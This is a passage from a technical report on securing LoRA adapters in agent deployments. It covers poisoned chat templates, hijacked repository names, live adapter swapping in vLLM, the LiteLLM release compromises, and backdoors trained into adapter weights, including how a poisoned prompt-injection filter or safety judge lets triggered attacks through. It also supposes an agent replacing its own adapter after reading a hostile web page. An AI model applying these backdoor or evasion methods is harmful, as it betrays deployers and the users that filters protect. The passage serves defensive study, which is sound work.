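The Transformers flaw involved `config.json`, which is part of a complete model. An adapter has its own file, `adapter_config.json`, but that file can still direct a loader to someone else's `config.json`.

The field `base_model_name_or_path` decides which base model the loader downloads when the developer's code gives only the adapter's name. To exploit this, a publisher could upload harmless safetensors weights and point to a base repository with a pickle file or a hostile configuration. Nobody has documented an attack that combines these steps, but each step is normal behaviour for the software. (Even an honest name can become unsafe if its owner deletes the account and somebody else registers it, which the next section covers.)

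The configuration can also specify a revision of the base model. This field is null in both of Hugging Face's sample files, so neither identifies the version its adapter was trained on.

Another field, `auto_mapping`, can name a Python library and a class inside it, such as the part of Transformers that defines the BERT model. PEFT's automatic loading class has used those values to import the library and find the class, and a deployer can check whether the installed version still does. The import can load only modules that Python can already find on the machine, so the field cannot deliver new code by itself. However, Python's search can include the folder from which a program starts, which is a good reason not to start one from inside a downloaded repository. For a language-model adapter, the field should be empty or name a Transformers module.

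### Tokenizer files and chat templates

Tokenizer files are data, but they affect every prompt and answer. The vocabulary file maps each token to a number. Changing an entry can give the model a different word from the one the user typed, or make the software print a different word from the one the model generated. In an agent, that word might be part of an email address in a tool call.

The chat template, a short program written in a template language called Jinja, gives a publisher more direct control. A normal template writes out each message with a marker for who sent it. A poisoned template could do the same and add one sentence to the system prompt, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on every invoice. It could also add the sentence only when a message contains a certain word, which would work much like a backdoor but require no change to the weights.

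Transformers renders templates in a restricted mode meant to block their access to Python's own functions, so the main danger is the text they produce. That text does not appear in LangGraph's saved messages, which contain the user's input, tool outputs and the model's replies, because the template runs afterwards, in the model server or the model object. A developer reading the agent's logs would see an ordinary system prompt and a strange answer.

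A poisoned template is much easier to find than a backdoor in weights, because a person can read it. The developer can also run the same test conversation, including a system prompt and a tool result, through the adapter's template and the base model's official one, then compare the outputs. A difference may be innocent, such as a new marker that the publisher used in training. The test can miss a condition that depends on a rare word, so somebody should read the template too.

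### Malicious models and what scanning finds

Attackers have already used Hugging Face to distribute harmful files. *LLM Poisoning* (Trodet, 2025) mentions models with a manipulated pickle file that hid a reverse shell, which started when the model was loaded. A reverse shell is a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands.

A larger attack required victims to run a script, `loader.py` or `start.bat`, rather than exploiting a loading flaw. In 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place on the hub's trending list, according to Pluto Security. It collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours before it was removed. It contained a program that stole browser data, Discord credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

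The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims because it includes people who never ran the script, and possibly automated downloads. The case does show that a harmful repository can become very popular before anyone removes it, so a new adapter's place on the trending list is almost no evidence that it is safe. Restricted loading would not have protected someone who followed the instructions and ran the script by hand.

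In Terax's repository, the hub's file scan labels the description, configuration, weights and tokenizer files "Safe". It marks `training_args.bin` as a pickle and lists the functions the file would import, so a reader can check for any that a record of training settings shouldn't need. The pickle mark doesn't mean the file is harmful, because harmless pickle files also import functions.

Scanners miss some malicious files. They also check files one at a time, but some of the dangers above depend on how a loader interprets a field or what a second repository contains. A sensible policy is to reject the files a scan flags and treat the rest as unchecked.

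### Load-time fixes, in order

1. **Accept only safetensors.** Since all three loaders fall back to pickle, the check has to happen before they see the folder. A build script can copy `adapter_model.safetensors` and `adapter_config.json` into a clean folder, leave everything else behind and stop with an error if either is missing. This also removes `training_args.bin`, which serves no purpose in a running agent. Few publishers should find the rule a burden, because Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows the library's own training tool saving adapters as exactly those two files.

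2. **Keep remote code off and the loaders up to date.** The setting needs Transformers 5.3.0 or later and vLLM 0.14.0 or later to close the two flaws described above. PyTorch should be at least 2.6, and preferably a current release, given the later flaw in restricted mode. A machine that doesn't use downloadable kernels can do without the `kernels` package.

3. **Review the configuration and template files.** They are short enough for one person to read in a few minutes. The adapter's configuration should name the expected base model, and `auto_mapping` should hold nothing unusual. For a complete or merged model, `config.json` needs the same attention, especially `auto_map`, any field whose name begins with an underscore and any value that looks like a repository name. The tokenizer and the template should come from the official base repository unless the adapter really needs its own.

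4. **Convert or load unknown files in an isolated process.** Sometimes the only copy of a useful adapter is a `.bin` file. The deployer can open it in a temporary container that has no passwords, hub tokens or cloud credentials, and no network connection once the download has finished. A script in the container reads the file in restricted mode and saves the matrices as safetensors. Only that new file leaves the container, and the deployer then deletes the rest. The container matters because the restricted reader may have another flaw that nobody has reported yet.

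The first and third steps take very little effort and address most of the harm a poisoned adapter repository can do at load time. The fourth takes more work, but it is the only one that still helps if the loader itself has a security flaw. Because such a flaw is possible, the model server should run without the agent's tool credentials even after every file has passed review.

None of these steps protects against a backdoor in the weights. Converting a pickle file to safetensors leaves every weight unchanged, including those that make the model misbehave. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a backdoored adapter on a public platform as a distinct type of attack, in which the attacker needs no control over the victim's training.

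## Knowing which adapter is running

A deployer can review an adapter's files and later serve different ones. The agent's code contains only a label, which is linked to the weights through a hub name, a download, a folder and a running server. Someone can change any of these without changing the agent's code.

### Names that move

A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of its versions, each with its own commit ID. Loading an adapter by repository name alone, as in the recipes above, fetches the newest version on the default branch, usually `main`. If a company starts two servers a week apart with identical settings, they can therefore run different adapters, even with no attacker involved.

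The owner of a name can change too. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account. The new owner can then create a repository with the old title and receive every request that still uses the old address. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells assessments of AI systems.

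A deployer may not notice the change. If the repository was deleted with the account, requests fail with a "not found" error until someone registers the name again, which gives the deployer some warning. If the publisher transferred the repository to another account before deleting the old one, the hub redirects requests for the old name, so they keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a repository with the same title, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's files, but the deployer sees no interruption.

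Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They searched each platform's catalogue for Hugging Face models whose author accounts no longer existed. They then registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that would connect back to their machine. Both platforms deployed the replacement, which gave the researchers access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim.

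The tests used complete models, not adapters, and those models ran code. But the hub looks up adapter names the same way, and a replacement adapter could do harm through its weights alone.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have gone, so that customers cannot deploy them on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Google's scan does not protect deployers who download models directly from the hub.

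### From a floating name to a fixed file

Pinning fixes a component to one exact version. In this example, the organisation and adapter are invented:

```
# Floating name: whatever is newest at download time
--lora-modules billing=example-org/billing-lora

# Commit: one version, downloaded once
hf download example-org/billing-lora \
  adapter_config.json adapter_model.safetensors \
  --revision FULL_COMMIT_ID --local-dir /srv/adapters/billing

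# Hash: the exact bytes, checked before every start
sha256sum --check /srv/approved/billing.sha256

# vLLM then loads only the local copy
--lora-modules billing=/srv/adapters/billing
```

The `--revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag, which the publisher can move, so the deployer should give the full commit ID. New uploads to `main` then have no effect. If a stranger takes over the account name and recreates the repository, it will not normally contain the old commit, so the download will fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning this way and, for sensitive systems, keeping a copy in storage the company controls.

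A deployer who relies on a commit ID still trusts the hub to return the right files for it. The hub also controls names, redirects and any hashes shown on an adapter's page, so an intruder with enough access could change the file and the published hash together. The deployer can avoid this problem by computing a SHA-256 hash from the reviewed copy, because changing a single number in the file gives a different hash. The list of approved hashes needs to be stored where the people and programs that can write to the adapter folder cannot edit it.

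The hash check has to cover the configuration file as well as the weights. The constant α is in `adapter_config.json`, and raising it from 32 to 320 would make the adapter's correction ten times stronger without changing the hash of the weights file.

The deployer needs to pin the base model separately, because the adapter's configuration may not do so. In vLLM, they can use the server's `--revision` setting or load the base model from a local folder.

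Server settings can also change the model without changing any file. vLLM's `--lora-target-modules` option applies an adapter to only some of the matrices it was trained to correct. The option is for performance tuning, but it produces a combination that the reviewer may never have tested. Similarly, if a request contains two types of input, such as speech and images, and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither. A record of what is running should therefore include the start command, and tests should use the same command.

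Pinning delays updates. This is a serious concern for software such as Transformers, where an old version may contain a known security flaw, but it matters much less for an adapter in safetensors format, which contains no code to patch. The deployer can keep the pinned version until a newer one offers something useful, then review the new version before switching.

Pinning cannot make up for a poor review. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since the hash was recorded. If the adapter already had a backdoor then, pinning preserves it.

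### Replacing an adapter on a live server

vLLM can accept new adapters after it has started, through the web addresses `/v1/load_lora_adapter` and `/v1/unload_lora_adapter`. Both are off unless the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. vLLM's maintainers warn against using the feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. vLLM's documentation previously had a milder warning, which called the feature risky because users might take part in managing adapters.

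Hepburn tried the feature for Red Hat with the poisoned email adapter:

1. He sent four test prompts to the base Qwen model, which answered them without sending data to an outsider.
2. He sent the server a request containing a new name, `pharma-backdoor`, and the path of the adapter. The server added the adapter to its list of models without restarting.
3. He repeated the prompts under the new name. The two harmless prompts produced normal behaviour, and the two with confidential drug data set off the hidden email.
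4. He sent a request to unload the adapter, and the server's list again showed only the base model.

Hepburn writes that such an attack leaves no persistent artifacts and nothing in the audit log beyond an ordinary success code. That's an exaggeration, because a copy of the adapter must already be on a disk the server can reach or arrive as a download. Ordinary request logs may also record the calls. He is right that an operator who checks the model list after the attack will see nothing unusual.

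A real attacker would also need to get the company's agent to use the malicious adapter. Hepburn's test program requested `pharma-backdoor` by name, but a company's agent would keep requesting the label in its own settings. An attacker could load an adapter under a new name and query it directly, but the server returns tool calls to the program that made the request, and the attacker's program would not have access to the company's mailbox.

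To affect the agent, the attacker would have to put the new weights behind the label that the agent already uses. vLLM documents an option for this, `load_inplace`, which replaces an adapter under the same name and is intended for reinforcement learning. After a hostile replacement, the agent's code, its settings and the model name in its logs would look the same. Hepburn did not test this version of the attack, but the documented behaviour makes it the more worrying one.

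#### Who can reach the server

Once the variable is set, any program that can send a request to the vLLM server may be able to change its adapters. Red Hat lists several ways an attacker could get this access: being on the same network, or using a compromised helper program that runs alongside the server, a developer account with too many permissions, or a hijacked build pipeline.

An API key may not stop an agent from changing its own adapter. The address for loading adapters begins with `/v1`, as the chat address does, so the key that lets an agent send chat requests probably also lets it load an adapter. An agent with the key and a tool for sending arbitrary web requests could replace its own adapter after reading a hostile instruction on a web page. This is an inference from how the server works, and nobody appears to have reported such a case.

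Red Hat also recommends a network rule that lets only the company's gateway connect to vLLM. Its sample rule is looser than the accompanying comment suggests, because it also admits every program in one other group of services. Such rules filter by sender and port, so they can't block requests to load an adapter while allowing chat requests. The gateway itself has to reject requests to the addresses for loading and unloading adapters.

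Most deployers can avoid the problem by leaving the variable unset and naming the approved adapters with `--lora-modules` when the server starts. Changing an adapter then requires a restart, which leaves a record and allows the hash check to run. The adapter folder still needs protection from changes, because a server with more adapters than fit in memory may drop one and later reload it from disk without a restart.

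Some platforms don't allow this simple arrangement. AIBrix is an open-source system that manages vLLM on clusters, and its documentation page *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the variable as required for its adapter feature. The sample configuration also makes the server accept connections on every network interface. That's normal inside a cluster, but it means only the network rules and the gateway protect the server. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which can manage vLLM servers, has its own interface for loading and unloading adapters, which is off by default.

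#### Adapters fetched on request

With the same variable set, an operator can install a plug-in that finds adapters automatically. When a request names a model the server has not loaded, the plug-in looks for an adapter with that name, and the server loads it, answers the request and keeps the adapter available. vLLM includes two such plug-ins:

- **Local folder.** The plug-in looks for a subfolder with the requested name. Anyone who can create a folder there can add an adapter.
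- **Hugging Face.** The plug-in downloads adapters from repositories on a list that the operator supplies. The documented list contains repository names without revisions, so the contents can still change. The maintainers call remote downloads insecure and say that the feature is not for production.

An operator can also write a plug-in for another source. If several plug-ins are active, the server uses the first adapter it finds, so it can load a folder from one source instead of the approved adapter with the same name in another.

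With these plug-ins, an ordinary chat request can start an adapter download, so a gateway that blocks only the loading endpoint won't prevent it. The gateway should also check each request's "model" field against a list of approved labels.

To check whether an adapter has been unexpectedly replaced, deployers can record the model's next-token probabilities for a few fixed prompts when they approve the adapter, then repeat the measurement on the running server. A different adapter will almost certainly give different probabilities. Hardware and the way the server groups requests also cause small differences, so the comparison needs some tolerance. This method is good at catching mix-ups but less reliable against an attacker who added a backdoor to a copy of the approved adapter, since the two adapters might differ very little on ordinary prompts.

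### What a signature proves

A stored hash doesn't help with a first download, because the deployer has nothing to compare it with. A digital signature gives some evidence at that point. The signer uses a private key to produce a value for the file that no other key could have produced, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The meaning of a valid signature depends on who holds the key. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that when a registry (a public site for software packages) signs a file, the signature shows that the bytes match what somebody uploaded. This protects users if a mirror site later alters the file. But the registry will also sign a release that a thief uploads with a stolen password.

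A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a file came from. It can name the source repository, the commit and the automated process that built the file. Several registries also offer trusted publishing, in which the build process receives a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent password to steal. Nesbitt notes that anyone who takes control of the build process can still publish with its identity.

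#### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call many models through one interface. It is a Python package, not an adapter, but its history is a good test of signing because it was attacked twice in 2026, once before and once after the company tightened its release process.

In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* suggests that they used a maintainer's compromised account. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that the source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Even a short exposure can do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply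 chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, separate repositories for testing and release, signed Docker images (packaged copies of the program) and release tags that nobody can move after publication. Each release also needed approval from an account tied to one device in the company's office.

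The second attack got past all of this. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a mistake made in May, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.
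2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter one of the company's internal systems and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. This gave the attacker access to every repository and a way to steal two engineers' tokens.
3. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to speed up bug fixes, so that any two engineers could make a release.
4. On 21 October, the attacker changed the release pipeline to take its source from a lookalike project, Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

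LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0. A user who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an early German news report, adds that the official source code for that version did not contain the malware. (Early reports also blamed tokens in LiteLLM's logs, an explanation the company replaced on 23 October.)

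According to Help Net Security, the build record for the Docker image listed the lookalike repository as its source. A user who compared that name with the expected one could have rejected the image even though its signature was valid.

Few users make such comparisons. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes the work this takes for the container images of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters. For every project, the user has to know who builds the image, which identity signs its record, and which build system and repository to expect. The Kubernetes project now offers signed summaries to reduce that work.

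PyPI has also made the evidence easier to see. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes warnings that appear when a release comes from a different repository or build process than the previous one. Someone still has to judge each warning, because an organisation may only have changed its name. It is unclear whether these warnings would have caught the October release, since the lookalike supplied the source code but LiteLLM's real pipeline published the package.

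Pinning was the better protection that day. The malicious package was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and the movable Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours. Earlier versions were safe, so a system pinned to one was unaffected unless somebody upgraded it in that window.

Download figures suggest that many systems avoided the bad version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites the security company Wiz's estimate that this version received about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in an average 104 minutes. On those figures, about four in five downloads during the attack were of other versions, and pinning probably explains much of this. The calculation is rough because traffic varies through the day and the two figures come from different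 companies.

LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key. In November, it moved to keyless signing, which gives the build process a temporary credential, so there is no longer a permanent key to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the build process.

Deployers can apply the same lesson to LangGraph, PEFT and vLLM, which are also Python packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends listing exact versions with their hashes and installing them with pip's `--require-hashes` option. Pip then won't install any file whose hash doesn't match.

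### Signing adapters and keeping an inventory

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It can sign an adapter's folder the same way, so one signature can cover the weights, the configuration and the chat template.

A publisher's signature on a community adapter can show that version 2 was signed with the same key as version 1, and an intruder on the hub could not forge it without that key. It can't show that the publisher is honest, because a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored adapter with their own key.

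A company gets more from signing adapters itself. After the review, the reviewer signs the list of hashes, and the script that starts vLLM refuses any adapter without a valid company signature. The signature means that a known person approved exactly these files. LiteLLM's experience suggests keeping the signing key away from the build system and requiring sign-off from two people whose accounts an intruder cannot take over together.

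| Event | Pinned commit | Deployer's stored hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher uploads new weights | Old version stays in use | Detects the change | Valid |
| Stranger takes over a deleted name | Download fails | Detects the change | Fails if the deployer expects the original key |
| Hub or mirror returns an altered file | May not detect it | Detects the change | Fails |
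| Thief takes over the publisher's release process | Old version stays in use | Detects the change | Valid |
| Someone replaces the adapter on a live server | No effect | No effect after start-up | No effect after start-up |
| Publisher trained in a backdoor before the review | No effect | No effect | Valid |

A component inventory, which software teams call a bill of materials, lists everything in a deployment with versions, hashes and sources. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models. For an agent with a community adapter, a useful entry would include the adapter's repository and commit, the hashes of its files, the base model and its commit, the source of the tokenizer and chat template, the vLLM version and start command, and the reviewer's name.

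An inventory is most useful after a component is found to be compromised. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1.107.0, a company with a current inventory could search for that version to find the affected machines instead of inspecting each machine. The same search would work for a backdoored adapter if the inventory recorded its hash. A search by name could miss copies, because the publisher may have uploaded the same file under several names.

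There is little evidence on how widely people sign or list adapters. Red Hat's Hepburn writes that nobody signs a safetensors file and calls the lack of signing for adapters a gap to close. His first claim is too sweeping, since a tool for signing these files exists. Red Hat's registry for recording approved adapter versions was still a preview feature in September 2026. Kubernetes also says that few people check provenance, but it is referring to container images, where the tools have existed for longer. Neither source offers a survey or a count, but both suggest that deployers should expect most community adapters to be unsigned.

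An inventory also goes out of date when someone loads an adapter by hand. Comparing the inventory with the vLLM server's list of models every day would catch an unfamiliar label if the adapter was still loaded at the time. The comparison could miss an adapter replaced under an approved label, which is another reason to leave live loading off.

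## Backdoors trained into adapter weights

Checking an adapter's hash or signature will not detect a backdoor in its weights. A publisher can add one without special software by fine-tuning the adapter in the usual way, on data that mixes ordinary examples with some that contain the trigger.

### How training ties behaviour to a trigger

Fine-tuning adjusts the adapter's matrices to make the desired output for each training input more probable. Lelle poisoned the training data for a prompt-injection filter, starting with 546 clean, labelled prompts from a public collection. Lelle copied some of the injections, put the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies benign. The originals stayed in the set with their correct labels.

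Each copied prompt appears twice with opposite labels, once with the trigger and once without. An adapter that ignores the trigger must get one of the two wrong, so training pushes it towards using the trigger. The ordinary examples keep the filter accurate and confine the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger.

Lelle also looked for the part of the model where the trigger takes effect. In the experiment, a poisoned adapter let through 73% of 30 triggered injections. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those a clean adapter produced on the same prompts. Replacing the outputs of the "down" matrices in a band about two-thirds of the way through the model cut the rate to 3%, while replacing those of the value matrices never brought it below 47%. The backdoor in this adapter therefore depended on a fairly small part of the model.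 This finding is of limited use to a deployer, who would need a clean adapter for the same task and some triggered prompts to locate that part. The experiment also covered only one pair of adapters.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned almost nothing about the trigger. With 25, about 4% of the training set, the backdoor worked every time. To fill in the range between, Lelle trained three adapters for each count from 15 to 24, varying which injections were copied and the random starting weights. A smaller set of runs used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average attack success rates.

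| Poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 18 | 46% | not tested |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 22 | 69% | not tested |
| 24 | 94% | not tested |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

On the smaller model, the rate rises unevenly. It was lower at 22 examples than at 20 and varied widely between runs at 22, so an attacker with few examples depends partly on which injections the copies come from. By 23 examples, the choice of injections no longer mattered much. From 15 to 24 examples, average accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, close to the clean filter's score.

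The larger model needed fewer examples. Its success rates ranged from 3% to 58% across three runs with five examples, and the attack was reliable by 15. Lelle concludes that a deployer cannot expect a bigger base model to offer protection, which seems right for these two models but is not a general rule. Li and colleagues compared several attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Some attacks that edit weights directly worked on older models but lost much of their effect on newer ones.

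The backdoor's success also depends on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 let through 53% of triggered injections on average, while adapters of rank 16 and rank 32 let through all of them. The rank-8 adapters were just as accurate on ordinary prompts. Accepting only low-rank adapters is probably not a reliable defense, because the publisher chooses the rank and can probably make up for a low one with more poisoned examples, though Lelle did not test that combination.

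The small number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor matters more when an honest publisher's data has been tampered with than when the publisher is the attacker, who can use as many as they like. A deployer could avoid a stranger's filter by training one on the same public collection, but would then be trusting everyone who contributed to it. In a set of 546 prompts, a couple of dozen bad rows would be enough to plant a backdoor.

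### When the poisoned component is a security filter

A developer might add a filter like this to a LangGraph agent as an extra node that checks web pages and emails before the main model reads them. Because the filter reads text from strangers, an attacker can easily deliver the trigger by writing a web page that contains a hostile instruction and cites the internet standard that triggers the backdoor. The filter labels the page benign, and the agent then reads the instruction.

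Lelle's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot insert text into a particular user's prompts. This limitation hinders attacks on most adapters but hardly applies to a filter, because anyone who can email the company can supply some of the filter's input.

The failure is also hard to notice, because a backdoored filter only has to return the label it returns for every harmless document, while a backdoored chatbot has to produce something strange that a user may notice. The filter's logs would show a benign result for a page that cites a technical standard. The developer may also have given the agent more permissions because the filter was there, which would leave the agent worse protected than if it had no filter.

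These results come from one author's preprint, which covers one classification task and 60 test injections. The same counts may not apply to adapters trained for more complicated tasks, such as long conversations or tool use.

### What the adapter learns to recognise

The training data contained one exact trigger phrase, but the adapters also responded to other prefixes. Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections to see which would trigger the backdoor. The table shows results for some groups of prefixes. The Llama figures are from the two adapters, out of three, in which training produced a strong backdoor.

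| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B, 25 examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 examples | Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 90% and 97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 96% | 21% and 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 90% | 22% and 27% |
| Other standards with a section number, such as ISO 27001 | 20% | 17% | 43% and 48% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 5% | 23% and 27% |
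| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 19% and 22% |

The backdoor in the Qwen adapters responded to the letters "RFC" followed by a number. Changing the number, section or capitalization made little difference, but citing another standard in the same kind of sentence mostly disabled it. In the adapter trained on 50 examples, 96% of other RFC citations triggered the backdoor, compared with only 17% of similar citations to other standards.

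A likely reason is that every poisoned example contained the same phrase, so an adapter could fit the data equally well by responding to "per", "RFC", "section" or the whole phrase. Responding to one distinctive word is simpler than memorising eight tokens, and nothing in the design penalised the adapter for also reacting to RFC 9110.

The Llama adapters learned a different trigger from the same data. They reacted to prompts that began with the lowercase letters "per". Prefixes that began this way succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for all other prefixes. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per". Lelle says it is unknown why the two models learned different triggers.

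A defender who has the adapter but not the trigger has to guess individual words, because testing a few examples from a category can miss the backdoor. Someone who suspects that citations set it off could reasonably test well-known standards, such as ISO 27001 or a NIST publication. On the Qwen adapters, this would give only a faint signal, and the tester would have to include an RFC to get a strong one. On Llama, a prompt that began with "see RFC 2119" would show very little, while almost any prompt starting with "per" would reveal the problem.

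A clean adapter lets through almost no injections whatever the prefix, so a rate of 17% stands out to a tester who has a clean adapter for comparison. Lelle's claim that a defender who tests broad categories "misses the backdoor entirely" is therefore slightly overstated. Lelle's own detector, a method for testing adapters before deployment, uses such small differences.

Lelle trained three more Qwen adapters on a second trigger, the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which contains no single rare word like "RFC". The backdoor was weaker, at 79% on average, but the adapters had learned the phrase as a whole. They still reacted if one word changed, and they scored 3% or less on every group of unrelated prefixes. An attacker can therefore trade some reliability for a backdoor that is much less likely to be found by accident.

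### What happens when adapters are combined

Deployers and publishers often combine adapters, for example to add a company's writing style to a model that already has a medical adapter. In the simplest method, the software adds both corrections to each matrix of the base model:

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here, s₁ and s₂ set the strengths of the first and second adapters. If the second adapter contains a backdoor and s₂ is at its full value, the correction that produces the backdoor is applied in full. The first adapter may weaken the backdoor by changing the data that flows through the model, but the arithmetic does not remove it.

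Some tools instead add the small matrices before multiplying them. The result then contains cross terms:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products were in neither adapter, which is one reason why a combination can behave unlike either of its parts.

The LoRATK study demonstrates an attack that merges an adapter trained only for the backdoor with adapters that other people made for useful tasks. The attacker does the harmful training once and can then produce many poisoned adapters. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that such merging attacks assume similar tasks and shared data sets, which an attacker may not have.

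Before LoRATK, *The Philosopher's Stone*, by Dong and colleagues, described attacks that hide a backdoor in an adapter for a language-model agent. One of them, Fusion, adds an over-trained malicious adapter to a clean one. Chen and colleagues used an adapted form of Fusion as a baseline. It succeeded on 21% to 64% of triggered inputs, depending on the adapter attacked, so a separately trained backdoor often survives a merge in weakened form.

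The strength settings make a large difference. In another test, Chen and colleagues averaged clean and poisoned adapters for four tasks with fixed weights. The backdoor worked 13% to 29% of the time when the poisoned adapter had a low weight, and 68% to 83% of the time when it had a high weight. They had trained these poisoned adapters specifically to fit the clean ones, so an accidental combination might do less harm.

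Deployers cannot rely on merging to remove a backdoor from an adapter, and testing each adapter alone gives only weak evidence of how the combination will behave. The final model needs its own tests, at the exact adapter strengths the agent will use. The build record should name every adapter that went into the model, because an honest publisher may have unknowingly merged in a poisoned one.

### Altering a published adapter without its training data

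An attacker can also start from an adapter that people already trust. The original training data would be useful for this, but publishers seldom release it. Chen and colleagues examined 311 adapters and found that only 35 had fully public training data. Their method, called CBA, works from the published weights and documentation:

1. A separate language model writes prompts that suit the adapter's task, and the adapter itself supplies the answers. The software favours prompts that activate parts of the adapter which earlier prompts did not reach.
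2. The attacker adds triggered examples and trains a second adapter. Its backdoor is too strong, so it also misbehaves on many inputs without the trigger.
3. The software measures how much each part of the original adapter contributes to the task. An adapter of rank r passes data through only r intermediate numbers at each matrix it corrects. One of the adapters had 512 such numbers in total, few enough to alter each in turn and record how the output changes.
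4. The attacker blends the two adapters, keeping more of the original in the parts that matter most for the task.

The last step lets the attacker adjust the backdoor without retraining. Using a larger share of the second adapter makes the trigger more reliable but also sets off the bad behaviour more often when the trigger is absent. Chen and colleagues call the frequency of these accidental activations the false trigger rate. They tested the method on six adapters from Hugging Face.

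| Adapter's task | Behaviour when triggered | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe | Labels harmful answers safe | 82% | 7% |
| General chat | Describes a politician negatively | 78% | 35% |
| Masking personal information | Leaves the information visible | 77% | 18% |
| Medical questions | Recommends a particular brand of medicine | 67% | 34% |
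| Russian satirical news | Adds a statement that the news is fake | 94% | 14% |
| Writing database queries | Writes a command that deletes a table | 94% | 26% |

The safety judge is the most worrying case. Like Lelle's filter, it protects another system. Its trigger was a polite stock sentence of the kind chatbots put before an answer, so it would not look odd in a log. Without the trigger, the unmodified judge already made the same mistake on 5% of inputs, and the backdoor raised that rate by only about two percentage points. The poisoned judge scored 95.4% on its ordinary task and the original scored 93.1%, so a deployer who compared them on accuracy would have picked the poisoned one.

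The backdoors in the other adapters were less well hidden. The poisoned chat adapter showed its bias in about a third of the responses to prompts about other subjects, which users would probably notice. Chen and colleagues still call the method highly stealthy, mainly because it causes fewer false triggers than the alternatives they tried. For the adapters with fixed trigger sentences, the false triggers include inputs that contained part of the sentence, so the false-trigger rate on everyday text could be lower.

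Automated checks did not do much better. PEFTGuard, which scans an adapter's weights, flagged none of the poisoned versions of the first four adapters in the table. A second tool, which analyzes the model while it runs, caught most of the versions triggered by a fixed sentence but at most about a quarter of those triggered by a topic.

An attacker can instead simply keep training the published adapter on poisoned examples, which achieved 64% to 86% success on those four adapters. On the safety judge, this matched CBA's success rate exactly but produced about twice as many false triggers. CBA's added complexity mainly makes the backdoor harder to notice.

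In either case, the attacker has to distribute a new file to deployers under some name. Deployers who have pinned the original publisher's adapter will not receive it. The risk is to those who find a copy under another account, perhaps with slightly better results claimed in its model card.

### Code-writing models

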